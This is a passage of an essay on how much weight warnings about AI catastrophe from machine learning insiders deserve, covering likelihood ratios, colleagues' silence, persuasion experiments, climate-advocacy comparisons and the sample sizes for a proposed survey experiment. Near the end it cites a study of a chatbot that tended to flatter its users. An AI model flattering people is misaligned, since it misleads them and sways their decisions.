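An honest insider's warning can also have a likelihood ratio close to 1 if his expertise doesn't help him recognise the danger. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* points out that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, like almost everyone else, failed to predict how quickly AI would advance in the years before 2023. It also argues that they bet on neural networks partly for a bad reason, which was that the networks resemble the brain. If knowing how to build a neural network is little help in predicting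 how a superhuman system would behave, an insider's warning deserves less weight than his credentials suggest.

Insiders do sometimes have relevant evidence. A comment below the same post says that Hinton became worried while working on a training method closer to how the brain learns. He came to think that backpropagation, the standard method, would always work better than anything modelled on the brain. A philosopher would be unlikely to discover this on their own.

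Other machine learning researchers, however, can examine Hinton's reasoning directly and already have much of the evidence behind his warning, so it should affect them less than it affects the public. But a professor could learn something new from the warning of an employee who has seen unreleased models, though a confidentiality agreement may prevent the employee from explaining what it is.

### Several warnings, and the colleagues who say nothing

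Suppose two insiders like the one in the top row warn, and each reached his opinion independently. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 25, and the hearer's estimate rises from 5% to 57%. If the second insider warned only because he trusted the first, his warning adds nothing and the estimate stays at 21%. If he was partly influenced, so that his ratio is 1.5, the estimate rises to 28%.

Employees of AI companies talk to each other and read the same internal documents. The eight who publicly agreed with Coxon therefore provide much less evidence than eight strangers would. Hubinger and Coxon, for example, worked at the same company and may have based their fears on the same information, which should count only once even if it is good.

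Insiders' silence is also evidence about the risk. In the example, an insider stays silent with probability 0.90 if the risk is serious and 0.98 if it isn't, so one silent colleague lowers the odds that it is serious by only about 8%. But if one researcher in a group of 20 warns and the other 19 say nothing, the estimate falls from 21% back to the original 5%, because a group of that size has a 27% chance of producing exactly one warning whether the risk is serious or not.

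Newspapers report on researchers who warn of catastrophe and seldom mention the colleagues who don't. In a profession with tens of thousands of members, some would warn even if there were no danger. Readers who forget this will be too alarmed by a single resignation. For the same reason, the number of people who signed a letter means little unless readers know roughly how many others had the chance to sign.

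The calculation assumes that silent colleagues were free to speak. An employee who would lose his job for speaking, or who thinks such things are better said inside the company, might stay silent even if he were certain of disaster. In that case, his silence is not evidence of what he believes. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem because they reach people who would never speak to a journalist, though many of those people don't reply.

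### Experiments on warnings about AI

Several recent studies have measured how people react to warnings about AI. Some varied the message and others varied nothing, but none varied who gave the warning. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave each participant one of five reading packets. Four described language models or recommendation systems in either human or neutral terms, and the fifth, labeled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks. The experiment did not compare the same articles under different bylines.

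The Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026 shows how much a listener's background can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median risk estimate among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after the event rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it, perhaps because they had already heard the arguments. The study had no control group, and everyone heard the same speakers.

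Field came closer to the right audience in his survey of people with machine learning experience. He randomly assigned them one of four texts:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and the author of a leading textbook
- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI fired in 2024
- a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention extinction, as a baseline

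Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but no text had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, Field could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more between two texts. Since each author wrote a different text, the ratings can't show whether readers preferred Russell or his argument.

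A pilot study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, in which 28 published researchers rated introductions to AI safety, has the same problem. Gates reports that the material they preferred tended to be both more technical and written by fellow researchers, so either could explain the ratings.

Conversation may work better than short texts. Gates also interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI* reports that five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People can be wrong about what changed their minds, and the study had no comparison group. But the result fits Chaiken's finding that people who care about a topic respond to the number of arguments.

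### What happened when climate scientists spoke out

Climate research provides the nearest measured comparison. Benegal and Scruggs (2018) showed Americans corrections of false claims about climate change and varied the party of the politician making the correction. Corrections from Republicans, whose party had mostly resisted climate policy, were the most effective at persuading people that scientists agree on the human causes of climate change. The size of the effect depended on the reader's own party.

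This supports the idea that unexpected speakers are more convincing, but the Republican who accepted climate science was reporting a consensus that anyone can check. A machine learning researcher who warns about AI is taking one side of a dispute within his own profession, and people who hear him can easily find an equally eminent colleague who disagrees.

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether scientists lose credibility by campaigning. They showed 1,235 American adults one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, which ranged from a report of recent findings to a call for a particular policy. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, likewise concludes that campaigning for widely accepted measures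 does little harm to a scientist's credibility with the public.

So a researcher's credibility may depend more on the remedy he proposes than on the danger he describes. If the public reacts to AI in the same way, a researcher who calls for safety tests should lose little credibility, while one who calls for a ban on more capable systems might lose more. People also wonder why a scientist is speaking. In an experiment described in *Controversy matters*, people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them even when he only reported findings, and they thought so more strongly when he argued for a solution.

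Joining a protest rather than only endorsing it doesn't seem to make much difference to a scientist's influence or credibility. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, told 2,856 Americans about protests against oil and gas drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in others he took part. Neither version reduced support for drilling. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (2026) adds that taking part did no more harm to the scientist's credibility than endorsing the protest. But it notes that the experiment included no scientist who stayed out of politics, so it couldn't show whether endorsing a protest had already reduced his credibility.

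The same review mentions a survey taken before and after the March for Science, a series of American rallies in 2017. Liberals thought better of scientists afterwards and conservatives thought worse of them. An average can therefore hide strong reactions in opposite directions, and this could easily happen among machine learning researchers too.

People who warn about AI often describe their own fear, as Bengio did when he wrote that the risks kept him awake. *Narratives of hope and concern?* says that researchers know less about how a scientist's feelings affect his credibility than about how campaigning affects it.

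These experiments all measured the public's reactions. *Advocacy* distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, the only people who can judge whether someone's research is objective. The scientists interviewed for it worried about both. A machine learning researcher could therefore convince the public but lose his peers' confidence, and the climate experiments can't show how often that happens.

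### An experiment that would answer the question

Suppose an experimenter gives machine learning researchers one short text each about advanced AI. Half read a warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and half read a reassurance that it almost certainly won't. Within each half, some readers learn that a machine learning researcher wrote the text, and the rest learn that a philosopher did. The two authors should seem equally prominent, and the texts should be equally long and confident.

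The experimenter could avoid deceiving anyone by using texts that a researcher and a philosopher wrote together. Each reader would see the name and job of only one co-author, and the experimenter would reveal the other afterwards.

Readers would then answer questions on all four outcomes:

- **Liking:** how warm and honest the author seems, and whether they would enjoy working with him.
- **Credibility:** how competent and unbiased he seems on this subject.
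- **Belief:** how likely they think a catastrophe is, both before and after reading.
- **Sanctions:** whether they would invite him to a workshop or recommend him for a grant, ideally with a real invitation at stake.

Experiments need to ask about credibility and belief separately, because people can distrust a source and still follow it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far they accepted its advice. People may treat human authors differently, but an experiment that measured only trust would not show whether readers who distrust an author still believe the warning.

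The experimenter should also ask readers whether researchers ought to give such warnings in public, and whether philosophers ought to. Without the answers, a difference in liking would be hard to explain. These questions should come last, so that they don't prompt readers to think about norms while rating the author.

The sample has to be large. Solving the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detection for n gives

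n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each cell. For d = 0.2, this is 392 per cell, or 784 people to compare the two authors of the warning.

Comparing reactions to a warning from a machine learning researcher with reactions to the same warning from a philosopher can't show whether readers object to the warning or prefer one kind of author. They might like philosophers less whatever the philosophers say. The experimenter therefore also has to measure the difference between the two when they give a reassurance, and subtract it from the difference when they give the warning. The result, called the interaction, contains the random error of four averages instead of two, so each group needs twice as many people for the same precision. There are also twice as many groups, so the experiment needs four times as many people in total.

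| What the experimenter wants to detect | Size | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap of 0.2 between the authors of the warning | 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| The same gap for the warning, and none for the reassurance | 0.2 | 784 | 3,136 |
| A gap of 0.2 for the warning, and 0.1 in the same direction for the reassurance | 0.1 | 3,136 | 12,544 |
| A gap of 0.2 for the warning, and 0.2 in the opposite direction for the reassurance | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |

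Testing four outcomes also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If the experimenter corrects for this by dividing the 5% threshold by four, the simple comparison needs about 560 people per cell instead of 392.

Few researchers answer surveys. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 87 of them, about 8%, reached the questions after the reading. AI Impacts also ended up with respondents from about 8% of the addresses it wrote to in December 2024. Split into four groups of 395, its 1,580 respondents would be just enough to detect a gap of 0.2 between the warning's two authors. The smallest interaction the experimenter could reliably detect with that sample would be about 0.28. To get 3,136 respondents at that response rate, he would have to write to about 39,000 people.

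Measuring belief before and after reading would reduce the number of participants needed to study it. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the experimenter can remove about half of the random variation and needs only about 200 people per cell for the simple comparison. This doesn't work for liking, because readers have no earlier opinion of an author they have never heard of.

Another way to need fewer participants is to have everyone rate both a colleague and an outsider. But rating both would reveal the purpose of the experiment, and in the German studies of blame, people's second judgements differed from their first. The experimenter could collect both ratings in random order, base the main test on the first, and use the second to check whether researchers change their standards once they can compare the two.
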